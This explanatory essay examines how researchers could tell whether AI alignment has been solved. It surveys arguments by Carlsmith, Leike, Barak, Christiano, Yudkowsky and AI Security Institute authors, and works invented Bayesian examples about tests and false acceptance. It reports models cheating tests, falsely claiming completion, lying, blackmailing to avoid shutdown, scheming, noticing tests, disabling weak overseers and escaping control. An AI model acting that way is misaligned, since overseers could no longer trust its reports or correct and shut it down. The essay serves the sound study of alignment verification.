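# Recognizing when AI alignment has actually been solved

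## What it would mean to know that alignment is solved

An AI system is aligned if its motives lead it to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is checking. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, published by the news outlet Transformer, distinguishes alignment from both morality and knowledge, and says that an aligned system could try to meet its user's demands but be too stupid to succeed.

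Most of the concern is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People can notice and correct a misaligned chatbot, but a misaligned superintelligence might competently resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, uses the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Misalignment makes this more likely, though experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The report also finds that since January 2025 models have become better at planning and at undermining oversight, which makes their capabilities harder to evaluate.

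Much of the research is about how to align such systems. A separate question is whether anybody would know that a method had worked. A sound method helps little if nobody can tell it from methods that only appear to work, or if some people can tell but those who decide what to build do not believe them. Verification means establishing that a proposed method works or that a particular model is aligned. It can fail through false acceptance, which is treating an unaligned system or a failed method as a success, or through false rejection, which is refusing or delaying a system or method that works.

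### What counts as success

To recognize a solution to alignment, people need some idea of what would count as one, and they use the term loosely. Joe Carlsmith has tried harder than most to define it. He works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, but says in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) that he speaks only for himself.

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) starts from two goals. "Safety" means avoiding a loss of control. "Benefits" means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases or faster science, whether or not people choose to use them. To solve the problem by his definition, somebody must achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents (systems that make and carry out their own plans), and become able to draw out those agents' main useful abilities safely.

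Humanity can also prevent failure without solving the problem. It "avoids" the problem as long as nobody builds superintelligent agents, as is the case now. It "handles" the problem if somebody builds them and keeps control but can safely use them only for a narrow range of work, such as mathematical research. Carlsmith calls any outcome with both Safety and Benefits a "victory", and Safety without Benefits a "costly non-failure".

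His standard is less demanding than some others in the field. He does not require a method that would stay safe up to the most powerful AI physically possible, let its users keep pace with the most reckless competitor, or remove the danger permanently. The AI need not fully share human values either. The earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, from 2024, says that superintelligences with quite different values would still satisfy the definition if people controlled them and got the desired work out of them. He also does not adopt a much laxer standard, under which it would be enough to get one spectacular technical feat from an AI with less than an even chance of killing everyone.

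Two people can agree on every fact about a method and still disagree about whether alignment is solved, because one wants a single superintelligence that does useful work without seizing power and the other wants a guarantee that extends to all its successors. An announcement of success means little until the speaker says which standard it meets. Even a true announcement might come too late. Carlsmith allows that one developer could solve the problem in his sense while a rogue AI from elsewhere was already loose.

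### Being right and knowing it

Carlsmith's notes break any AI safety goal into six components. Four describe the AI and the technique: what abilities the system should have, what it must not do, what work people should be able to get from it, and how well the technique competes with rival ways of building a similar system. The other two describe people's confidence. Verification is how sure they want to be that they have met the first four aims, and scaling is how sure they want to be that the same techniques would work on more capable models.

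He lists verification and scaling separately because success does not logically depend on either. "Strictly speaking, no verification is necessary", he writes. A superintelligence that is safe and useful remains so even if its makers don't know it. Scaling is also optional for anyone content to stop at the first superintelligence, but those who want to go further need at least that system's help in making the next one safe.

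Verification still matters a great deal in practice. Carlsmith uses the word to mean justifiable confidence, which does not require proof. In this sense, we can verify that no giant pot of green spaghetti is floating on the far side of the sun without going to look. He calls proceeding without such confidence a "cross-your-fingers" strategy, and he suspects that these strategies will be common. They leave developers unsure whether a system will try to take over, and therefore whether a catastrophe is coming. Poor verification also makes developers less likely to get a good system in the first place, because they train models by rewarding good outputs, which requires telling good outputs from bad ones.

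Confidence in a system's output can come from examining the output or from examining how it was produced. In Carlsmith's example, a buyer can measure how much electricity a solar cell yields, or can trust the cell because its maker has a long record of cells that work. Most people mix the two without noticing. But a sufficiently clever designer could build a cell that passes the buyer's measurements without doing what the buyer wants, so even the measurements depend a little on assuming that an ordinary company made it. That assumption fails when the designer is a superintelligence. A few outputs are still safe to check whatever their origin, such as two proposed factors of a number, which anyone can multiply. There is no such check for whether an AI will turn on its makers next year, and waiting to see would give the answer too late to be useful.

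### A method, a model and the next model

A claim that alignment is solved may mean that a method, applied competently to a certain class of models, produces aligned models. It may mean that one particular model, such as the one a company is about to release, is aligned. Or it may be a prediction that the method will still work on the next, more capable model.

None of these guarantees the others. A poor method can produce an aligned model by luck, and a botched training run can produce a misaligned one even when the method is good. A method may also work today only because people can still follow what the model is doing, and then fail on a successor whose work they can't follow. Carlsmith imagines physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check the answers only at the first two. If a model trained on the first level also does well on the second, that is some reason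 to trust it on the third. That reason no longer holds if the model can distinguish the problems whose answers people can check and behaves well only on those.

Each claim also needs different evidence. To show that one model is aligned, testers can examine that model. To show that a method works, they need to test it on many models, including some in which a failure would be detectable. To forecast that the method will work on future models, they need an explanation of why it works, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet.

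*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean assessing whether a system works as specified. It treats defining the system's purpose as a separate task. A model could meet its specification exactly and still do harm because its developers specified the wrong thing, so knowing that a model is aligned requires checking both the specification and whether the model meets it. The agenda also notes that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify this oversight. When AI does the evaluating, a clean report on one model depends partly on whether another model is aligned.

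### Four outcomes

Whether a method works and whether people believe that it works are separate facts, and they combine in four ways.

When the method works and developers believe that it does, they can use it to build and deploy superintelligent systems. This is the route to what Carlsmith calls victory, provided that nobody else causes a disaster with a worse method.

Developers make a false rejection when a method works but they don't believe it does. The benefits then arrive late or never. That may be the only loss if everyone waits, but if a less careful competitor goes ahead with an inferior method, the danger that the working method could have prevented arrives anyway.

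If an alignment method fails and developers know it, they can hold back and keep looking for one that works. The result is a costly non-failure for as long as they hold back. But knowing that nothing works does not ensure restraint, and a developer under pressure can still build the system and hope it turns out well.

In the remaining case, false acceptance, the method fails but developers trust it. They give the system access and responsibilities they would otherwise have withheld, and there may be no sign of a problem for some time. Carlsmith observes that power people hand over voluntarily makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For example, an AI that already does most of a laboratory's security work can sabotage that security more easily. The search for a real solution is also likely to slow, since few people fund work on a problem they consider solved. How much risk of false acceptance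 to take in order to avoid rejecting a method that works depends on how much harm delay would do.

### How an easy problem can still end badly

Carlsmith, in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), separates the inherent difficulty of the technical problem from civilization's competence in responding to it. He breaks competence into three main factors: progress on safety techniques, the ability to evaluate risk, and the ability to restrain development when it outpaces safety. He compares the situation to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime on the walls. The explorers have a heat-lamp that melts the slime (safety techniques) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation), and they can wait until the way is clear before stepping forward (restraint). Even excellent safety techniques are not much use if people can't tell where the risks are.

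Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that researchers have a 0.8 chance of finding a working method in time. If they find one, the chance that they recognize it as working is 0.6. If they recognize it, the chance that developers then adopt it is 0.7. The chance that all three happen is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336,

or about 0.34. This is a technically easy world, in which the research succeeds four times out of five, and yet the whole chain holds only about one time in three.

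The remaining 0.66 covers three kinds of failure. No working method exists in time in 0.20 of all cases, one exists but nobody recognizes it in 0.32, and researchers recognize one but developers do not adopt it in 0.14. A working method therefore exists in roughly seven in ten failures. Making discovery certain would raise the overall probability of success only to 0.42, while raising recognition from 0.6 to 0.8, with discovery unchanged, would raise it to about 0.45.

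The 0.34 is not a chance of survival, since humanity could also survive if developers used a sound method without knowing it was sound, or if governments kept anyone from building superintelligence. The steps also affect one another, because researchers who cannot judge methods well will have a harder time finding a good one. The chain is too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out false acceptance. In the cases where nobody has identified a working method (probability 0.52), developers may still believe that they have.

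### What one passed test is worth

Recognition usually comes by way of tests, and a passed test can say less than it seems to. Take 200 candidate models, again with invented figures. Half of them are aligned. The test is decent but imperfect: 95% of aligned models pass it, and so do 40% of misaligned ones, perhaps because they behave well whenever they might be under observation. That makes 95 aligned models and 40 misaligned ones among the 135 that pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

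P(aligned | pass) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70.

A pass raises confidence that a model is aligned from 50% to about 70%, so nearly a third of the models that pass are misaligned. A failure is far more informative, since it lowers confidence to about 8%. If only one candidate in ten were aligned to begin with, a pass would raise confidence to just 21%.

The test's main weakness is that 40% of misaligned models pass it. If every aligned model passed, confidence after a pass would rise only slightly, to 71%. If only 4% of misaligned models passed, it would rise to about 96%. Improving the test therefore mostly means making it harder for misaligned models to pass, and those are the models with a reason to try to pass it.

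More tests help if their errors are independent. Passing six such tests would bring confidence above 99%, but a model that passes the first by recognizing it as a test may pass all six the same way. Repeating a single test can weaken the evidence it provides. In 2025, a defender of trial and error with about six separate safeguards conceded on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that relying on the same tests many times creates selection pressure that undermines them. In the example, suppose a developer retrains a failing model and tries again, up to five times. If a misaligned model stays misaligned throughout and has a fresh 40% chance of passing each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of passing at least once. An aligned model is almost certain to pass as well, so the eventual pass raises confidence only from 50% to about 52%.

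Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and much of the disagreement about recognizing success is about what they are. Some researchers expect success to be visible when it comes. Others expect a convincing false solution to come first, or expect researchers to see problems that decision-makers miss. A few hold that only proof would settle the matter, or that nothing could. These groups disagree about whether a proposal is easier to check than to produce, what tests of models can show, whether competition rewards true safety claims, what certification failures in other industries imply, when to accept a claimed solution, and what evidence persuades executives and governments.

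## The view that success will be visible

Researchers who expect to recognize success usually expect the evidence to build up over many models rather than come from a single discovery. Developers find out how each model misbehaves, fix it and look again, and these researchers think enough rounds of this will show whether the fixes work. For most of the 2010s, many people in the field feared that alignment would have to work on the first try. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes how some of them have stopped fearing this. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, for instance, quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. He argues that new models cost so much, improve so slowly during training and have progressed so smoothly that none will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail many times and learn from it.

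Having many attempts at alignment helps only if developers can tell when one has failed, because otherwise they learn nothing from it about how to fix the next model. Jan Leike, Boaz Barak and Paul Christiano have made different arguments that developers do get usable signals.

### What improved in 2025

Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote the essay *Alignment is not solved but it increasingly looks solvable* (2026). He had been optimistic since 2022 but became worried in early 2025. Developers had begun to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. An old fear was that this would produce agents that pursue their own goals and deceive people about it, and several early models seemed to confirm it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models at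 the time would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote an internal memo about this, which he now says didn't age well.

His main evidence for the change is automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and it tries to draw misbehaviour out of the target model. A third model then judges the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a public tool for this. In a test using 111 starting instructions on 14 leading models, it drew out deception, subversion of oversight and cooperation with misuse. By Leike's measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was a lot more aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved over about the same period, and he rates GPT-5.2 equal to Opus 4.5.

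Leike calls the audit very imperfect but the best measure available, and says that fixed test sets, anecdotes and users' impressions are consistent with its results. His team also removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 better at noticing tests, and the finished model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. He was most struck by how little work the fixes took. To stop models from committing blackmail and similar acts, the team made some training examples, some practice prompts and some synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards. The measured rate of these acts fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there.

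Leike infers from this that developers can keep misalignment under control while they scale up reinforcement learning, but not that they could align a superintelligence. He says current work is "on easy mode" because people can still understand what models produce, and they rely on this when they write training data, check transcripts and judge whether a fix worked. Once models act in ways people can't follow, developers would be raising scores on a test they can't inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem and says nobody has solved it. His team spent much of 2025 on scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise work they could not judge unaided. They made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria for success, and they don't really know why.

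His way around this is to have AI do the hard part. Developers need only build a model that is as good at alignment research as they are, and that they trust to do it. Human researchers could still read its work, since alignment research is their own field. Many parts of the field also have a score already. One is "performance gap recovered", for experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor:

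PGR = (strong model's score − weak supervisor's score) / (ceiling − weak supervisor's score)

The ceiling is what the strong model scores when it learns from correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the strong model reaches 81%, it has recovered 0.7 of the gap. A reader of the essay objected that this number doesn't reflect the hard thing researchers want to study. The objection has some merit, because computing the ceiling requires correct answers, and nobody has those for the problems that worry Leike. Leike (2026) wrote on X in April that most alignment research is not very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

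### Barak's bounded gap

Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, accepts the trend but is less satisfied with it. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he drew capabilities, alignment, scheming and society's readiness for AI. The graphs are "fake" because they show his intuitions rather than data. Capabilities grow exponentially. Alignment also improves on several measures, including how well models follow their written specifications, but too slowly for the rising stakes. Models still lie, break under adversarial pressure and hack rewards, which means exploiting flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task.

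A reader asked what the vertical axis was, since steady additive gains in alignment can't keep up with capabilities that multiply. Barak answered that some kind of logarithmic scale would make sense: when capability grows tenfold, the probability of error should fall by some factor C. Suppose a model becomes ten times as capable and people give it work in which each error does ten times as much harm. Expected harm per task changes by a factor of 10/C. If C is 5, expected harm per task doubles even though the model is measurably better aligned.

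Barak thinks the best news is that alignment has kept improving even though models have arguably passed the point where people can supervise them reliably at scale. He connects this to the lack of significant scheming or collusion, which lets developers use some models to monitor others.

Several readers thought Barak had confused detected misalignment with actual misalignment. One imagined people in the 1600s whose survival depends on whether an iron atom weighs less than some tiny amount. Someone puts a shaving of iron on a balance, sees it read zero, and announces that iron is light enough. Barak replied with more graphs. He agreed that observed alignment can exceed actual alignment, because monitoring misses things and models may notice tests, but said that this "is not an unbounded gap".

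Whether the gap is bounded depends on the kind of misalignment. A model that gives a confident answer when it is unsure, or finds a loophole in a task, is still doing something related to its instructions, and a second model told to check the work will often catch it. The check is less reliable when a model covertly pursues its own long-term goals, because the second model may have such goals too and ignore its instructions. Barak accepts this distinction and thinks current models fall short in the milder way. His critics think later models will develop hidden goals, or that current ones already have them.

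One reader also questioned how much comfort to take from a low rate of scheming, and proposed splitting it into factors:

scheming = (resistance to correction) × (misaligned goals) × (evasion of guardrails) × (grasp of its own strategic position)

If the first three factors are each 0.3 and the last is 0.01, their product is about 0.03%. Raising the first three to 0.9 increases the product to only 0.7%, which might look like a flat line near zero on a graph. If the last factor, the model's strategic grasp, then also rises to 0.9, the product jumps to 66%. Barak wasn't sure he accepted the decomposition, but if it is even roughly right, researchers should measure the factors separately.

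*Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a post replying to Barak, objects that making Claude friendly is different from making superintelligence safe. Barak doesn't claim that current methods are good enough. He rejects the view that present models are aligned enough for AI to take over the research, and his earlier *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* says that an "AI scientist" will not solve safety. He expects many rounds of experiments, with AI helping. He differs somewhat from Leike, who hopes to leave the hardest part to an automated researcher.

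### Rehearsing the failure in a laboratory

Barak's bound depends on models not scheming. In a written exchange with Gabriel Alfour in December 2022, Christiano made an argument that also covers models that might scheme. Christiano was then at the Alignment Research Center and Alfour at the AI company Conjecture. Alfour was pessimistic partly because he thought researchers get so little feedback. People are bad at splitting large abstract concepts like "intelligence" and "alignment" into parts they can measure, or even agree on.

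Christiano answered that researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory beforehand. They would have clear measures of whether a fix worked, and reason to expect it to carry over to a real takeover attempt. He was less sure about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. He gave a little better than even odds that researchers could study that problem in the same way, if it arises at all.

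The experiment Christiano had in mind uses a deliberately weak overseer that at first catches and corrects an AI's attempts to cheat. Researchers then make the AI capable enough to disable the overseer. If the AI behaves well until that point and then disables the overseer, with no earlier failed attempts, they have a small version of the failure they fear most and can repeatedly test whether a proposed remedy prevents it. He also thought that most plausible methods come with partial tests of their own. If a method relies on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of models that aren't yet dangerous.

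Alfour did not expect good behaviour in the laboratory to carry over to the world. Suppose that people and a supervising AI can judge plans that play out within a day, and that a planning AI learns to avoid bad one-day plans. Later the planner becomes able to plan years ahead, and its supervisors approve a plan that goes wrong only after years. Christiano asked how the planner had acquired this ability, since the supervising AI learns from the same data and should have improved too. Alfour answered that the planner would pick up new techniques by acting in the world, and would gradually merge with its tools and notes into a larger system that nobody had aligned. Both considered this their main disagreement. Christiano conceded that few of his technical tools would help with such a system, but he saw it as a problem for later AIs.

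He himself raised a different weakness, which may be more serious. People train models with human evaluators, on text full of human judgements. A model might therefore learn to behave well under any overseer up to roughly human strength and fail only beyond that. An experiment with a weak overseer would then look like a success.

### Models that learn to look aligned

The main objection to all three men is that developers train against any misalignment they observe until they no longer see it, so a model may come to look aligned whether or not it is. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, says a clean assessment is evidence of alignment only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. For that, it says, the model must be unable to evade detection, and training must not have made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

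The earlier invented example of 200 models, half of them aligned, shows why the audit score alone can't distinguish training that repairs models from training that teaches them to hide the problem. If every aligned model passes the audit, along with 40 misaligned ones, about 71% of those that pass are aligned. The developer then retrains the 60 that failed until all 200 models pass. If the training repairs 50 of the 60 and teaches 10 to hide the problem, 150 of the 200 models are aligned, or 75%. If it repairs 10 and teaches 50 to hide the problem, only 55% are aligned.

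A reader put a version of this objection to Leike, who said he would be "pretty skeptical too" if automated auditing were the only evidence. He also cited interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, as well as researchers' own investigations and use by millions of people every day. He questioned whether there is any hidden misalignment to find. He argued that a model is neither aligned nor misaligned after its initial training on text, so the important question is how misalignment could arise later. Researchers study this with "model organisms", models that they deliberately make misaligned. So far they have had to try hard to produce misalignment, and more training on human feedback has removed it. These experiments are better evidence than an audit score because the researchers know what misalignment they introduced, though they still rely on tests to determine whether it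 is gone.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) bears directly on the objection. In the study, AI agents devised training methods against ten failures, including deception and reward hacking. For each failure, the agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept another benchmark hidden from them. The researchers scored each method by the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark failed to improve. For all ten failures, the top method also did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and separate Petri audits found less misbehaviour in almost every case. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the gains did not generalize.

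So training against visible failures can change behaviour more broadly, provided that the measures are varied enough. This is a good answer to the worry that developers merely train models to pass the tests. It is much weaker evidence about concealment, because most of the target models had only two to seven billion parameters and probably could not have planned to deceive anyone, and because Chen and colleagues left out the hard-to-supervise tasks on which Leike's team is stuck.

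Auditors can also miss models that hide nothing. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on two benign models and three saboteurs, which did not try to hide their behaviour. With a human involved, the audit distinguished the saboteurs from the benign models, but the automated auditor alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. Leike's headline measure is automated, so his case depends a good deal on the other evidence he cites.

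### What would count against them

Leike doesn't name a result that would change his mind, but his argument implies some. One is misalignment that appeared without anyone pushing for it, or that survived the usual retraining. Another is audit scores that kept improving while users and interpretability tools found worse behaviour. Evidence of this sort has changed his view before, since the bad results of early 2025 prompted his memo.

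Barak does say what would count against his view. If models become schemers, he writes, it will be hard even to measure their alignment, let alone improve it. But evidence of scheming would also be hard to collect, so he would probably have to rely on indirect signs, such as models colluding in staged tests or becoming harder to monitor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, already calls the lack of monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, alarming. A model that is hard to monitor isn't necessarily scheming, but Barak's case relies on monitors that would detect scheming.

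Christiano's 2022 position is the easiest to test. He saw no reason to expect a takeover driven by reward hacking without earlier warnings, either in the real world or in laboratory versions of the same failure. Serious failures of that kind without such warnings would count against him. Since then there have been plenty of warnings. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control several times and also hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. Christiano has become much more worried about the outcome. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) cites "the continued difficulty of alignment" and a meaningful risk of losing control of AI in the very near term. Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* reports that Christiano also warned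 that reinforcement learning could give agents an incentive to conceal what they do. If it does, the training that produces the most capable models would also weaken the warnings he was counting on in 2022.

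## The view that a convincing false solution is more likely

Warnings only help with failures that somebody notices. Some researchers think the most important failures will look like successes, so developers will build a dangerous system while believing they have made it safe.

### One critical try and no reliable judges

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an early statement of this view, lists 43 points about why artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is likely to kill everyone. He writes that the field of AI safety "does not have a recognition function to distinguish real progress". He blames this partly on incentives, because researchers can get funding for problems on which they can appear to succeed and so have little reason to try harder ones and fail. He also does not think that hiring geniuses from other fields would fix this.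 Many of them became known in fields where people can quickly tell good results from bad ones, and in alignment neither they nor their funders could tell which work was good.

He also argues that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, the first time they run a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. *AGI Ruin*, in the version edited by his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes nearly all of the danger to this requirement. He thinks that with unlimited retries, researchers would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He would accept a single great feat at less than even odds of catastrophe, a standard close to the lax one that Carlsmith declined to adopt.

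Either problem might be manageable alone. Bad judges do less damage when they can learn from failed attempts, and having only one attempt is less dangerous when good judges choose the method. With both problems at once, a field that has chosen the wrong method learns of its mistake only when the catastrophe happens.

In his reply, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there is a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often treats this as if people could learn nothing from experiments beforehand. That isn't entirely fair to the edited version, which says people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems. They actually disagree about how useful this information is. Yudkowsky thinks it helps only if researchers foresee the later problems, produce them early in a laboratory, and find solutions that still work in the dangerous system. His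 rough guess is that half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after systems start deceiving their operators by acting aligned.

Christiano doesn't think this ordering changes the odds much. If researchers fail to solve deception, the later problems make no difference, and if they solve it, they can then study those problems. This is a good answer if researchers can tell when they have solved deception, which Yudkowsky doubts. Christiano also concedes that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late.

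### How a search can end in false confidence

Yudkowsky asserts the lack of good judges more than he demonstrates it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a more detailed argument. It criticises the plan, which Leike favours, of handing alignment research over to AI agents. In the version it considers, each generation of agents works with human researchers on aligning the next.

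This work produces an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The assessment could be a formal document or one person's judgement. It needs to show a low risk and be calibrated, meaning that if assessments give many agents a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of those agents should turn out to be scheming. When the assessment is good enough, developers deploy the agent, which then helps assess its own successor.

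Bowkis and colleagues argue that even if the agents are honest and the research programme seems to succeed, its assessment could be badly wrong because of errors that nobody detects. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. The first agent could be a schemer and sabotage the research, or nobody could find a solution, in which case the researchers would know that they had failed.

They don't estimate how likely this is, but some invented numbers show how it could become the usual ending. Suppose that 5% of candidate methods work and always get a convincing assessment, and that 10% of the methods that don't work get one too. The chance that a candidate looks convincing is

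0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145.

A developer tries up to 20 candidates and stops at the first convincing one. The search ends with a working method about 33% of the time and with a false solution about 63% of the time. It fails visibly only about 4% of the time, since all 20 candidates would have to look bad. If better checking lets only 1% of failed methods look convincing, false solutions fall to about 11%, while visible failures rise to 29% and real successes to 59%. The kind of failure to expect therefore depends largely on how easily a bad method can look convincing.

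### Measuring something else instead

Bowkis and colleagues think bad methods will get good assessments fairly easily, because alignment research depends on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, the kind of work on which Leike's team made little progress. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. In the hard-to-supervise ones, human judgement is systematically flawed, so asking more people doesn't necessarily help.

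One such task is deciding what a measurement means. Nobody can safely put a very capable AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers have to use proxies instead, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models, and probes that read a model's internal activity. They then have to judge what a good result implies about the real system. Capabilities researchers have an easier task because they can usually train a model, measure the ability they want, and adjust.

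Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) is more hopeful. He says much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. A reader commenting on the essay replied with an example from biology. He had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would confirm both figures. The reader attributed the difference to a mistaken assumption about what one of the experiments measured, and somebody has to notice that assumption before anyone can correct it.

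Carlsmith answered that once an AI or a person had proposed the explanation, researchers could probably test it. He is less hopeful about questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle. His answer works for the brain chemicals, and probably for much of alignment research. It works less well for the final step, because directly testing whether a proxy predicts a superintelligence's behaviour requires running the superintelligence.

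### Ten tests with one blind spot

The other task is combining evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give some reason to think the next agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, they add up to a strong case. But all ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents develop their behavior. If that theory is wrong, all ten may fail to support the conclusion, even though each paper's own results are correct.

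A shared error matters far more than intuition suggests. Suppose that half of all models are misaligned, that aligned models always pass every test, and that each of ten tests passes 40% of misaligned models. If the tests are independent, the chance that a model with ten passes is misaligned is

(0.5 × 0.4¹⁰) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in 10,000. Now add a 10% chance that all ten tests have the same blind spot, which lets every misaligned model through. A misaligned model's chance of passing all ten becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰, which is almost exactly 0.1, and the result is

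(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.09,

or about one in 11. A developer who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 800, although nobody had made a mistake in any single test.

More tests of the same kind would hardly help, since five already bring the risk down to 9.8% and even a thousand would not bring it below 9%. But one additional test without the blind spot would cut the risk to just under 4%, even if it also passed 40% of misaligned models. This supports Leike's practice of checking audits against interpretability and users' experience, as long as those fail for different reasons.

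Dependence between papers is hard to detect. Some overlaps are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The dependencies can also change suddenly. For example, a new model might learn to manipulate its own training, which would undermine every paper that had assumed it couldn't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing from other fields that combine uncertain evidence, where researchers have proposed mapping the dependencies in a network of probabilities. Another option is to rely on a few decisive experiments, but if an AI picks them, people have to trust its choice.

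### Why AI-made errors may be harder to spot

Human science also contains long-lasting errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, without evidence for it. But Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-made research should be harder to spot.

The first is optimization pressure. Developers train agents to produce research that human judges approve of. Training removes the mistakes that judges notice, so the remaining errors are concentrated where judges are worst at spotting them, even if the agents have no intention to deceive.

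Agents also make alien mistakes, which people don't expect because people wouldn't make them. In the paper's example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer might catch that mistake, but models can pick up much subtler clues about who wrote a text, and few reviewers would look for those.

The remaining reasons are that agents' errors are more correlated, that agents produce more research, and that people may be unable to follow their arguments. Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the paper, explained the correlation problem in a comment on Leike's essay. He argued that individual scientists don't have wonderful judgement, but different groups make different mistakes and criticize each other. A field run by copies of one model, or a few closely related ones, loses much of that protection. The volume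 of research pressures reviewers to read quickly and makes hidden overlaps between results harder to find. A method for aligning superintelligence might also depend on concepts that no human has, in which case people could not find the errors.

Direct evidence for this view is limited. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models will claim successes they haven't earned, but not that people miss such claims, since testers caught these ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and they haven't measured whether AI-made research contains more hidden errors than human research. They propose an experiment that would help, in which one team has an agent hide mistakes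 in a collection of papers and another team looks for them.

Leike suggests that developers could have models replicate the most interesting results many times, or write a scoring guide for research and keep refining it until models find it hard to cheat. Replication should catch flukes and bad code, which may be most of the errors in practice, but it won't catch a wrong assumption that every copy of the model shares. Pfau also doubts that reviewers can single out the judgements that need checking, because an agent makes small ones throughout its work, down to which results to plot.

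### Why trial and error may not correct the mistake

Physicists abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Scientists often correct bad judgements in this way. They do so more reliably when hypotheses are easy to test, which is why Bowkis and colleagues think the process has worked better in physics than in psychology.

They expect the process to fail for alignment at the critical point, because an overly optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the same institute, describes alignment as lacking tasks with safe feedback, where people can try something, see what happens and adjust. Some alignment claims are "unsafe to verify" because the test could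 cause a disaster.

Garriga-Alonso expects developers to survive such mistakes because he thinks no single model will gain a decisive advantage. None has so far, and developers have recovered from misjudging their models. This may remain true for a while. But in the automated plan, a misjudged agent can help produce the next assessment, so an error can spread through several generations without a dramatic failure to reveal it.

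### The two proposed remedies

If iteration is unreliable, agents need to be good at hard-to-supervise tasks before anyone depends on them. Ordinary human feedback won't make them good at these tasks, because approval doesn't show that the work is correct. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

One approach is generalization, in which developers train an agent on a related task that people can score and hope the skill carries over to a harder one. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and so become good at designing a new test that reveals whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the results of flawed tests. Developers also can't check whether the skill has carried over, because they can't judge the harder task. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts how training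 generalizes or a better way of judging the work.

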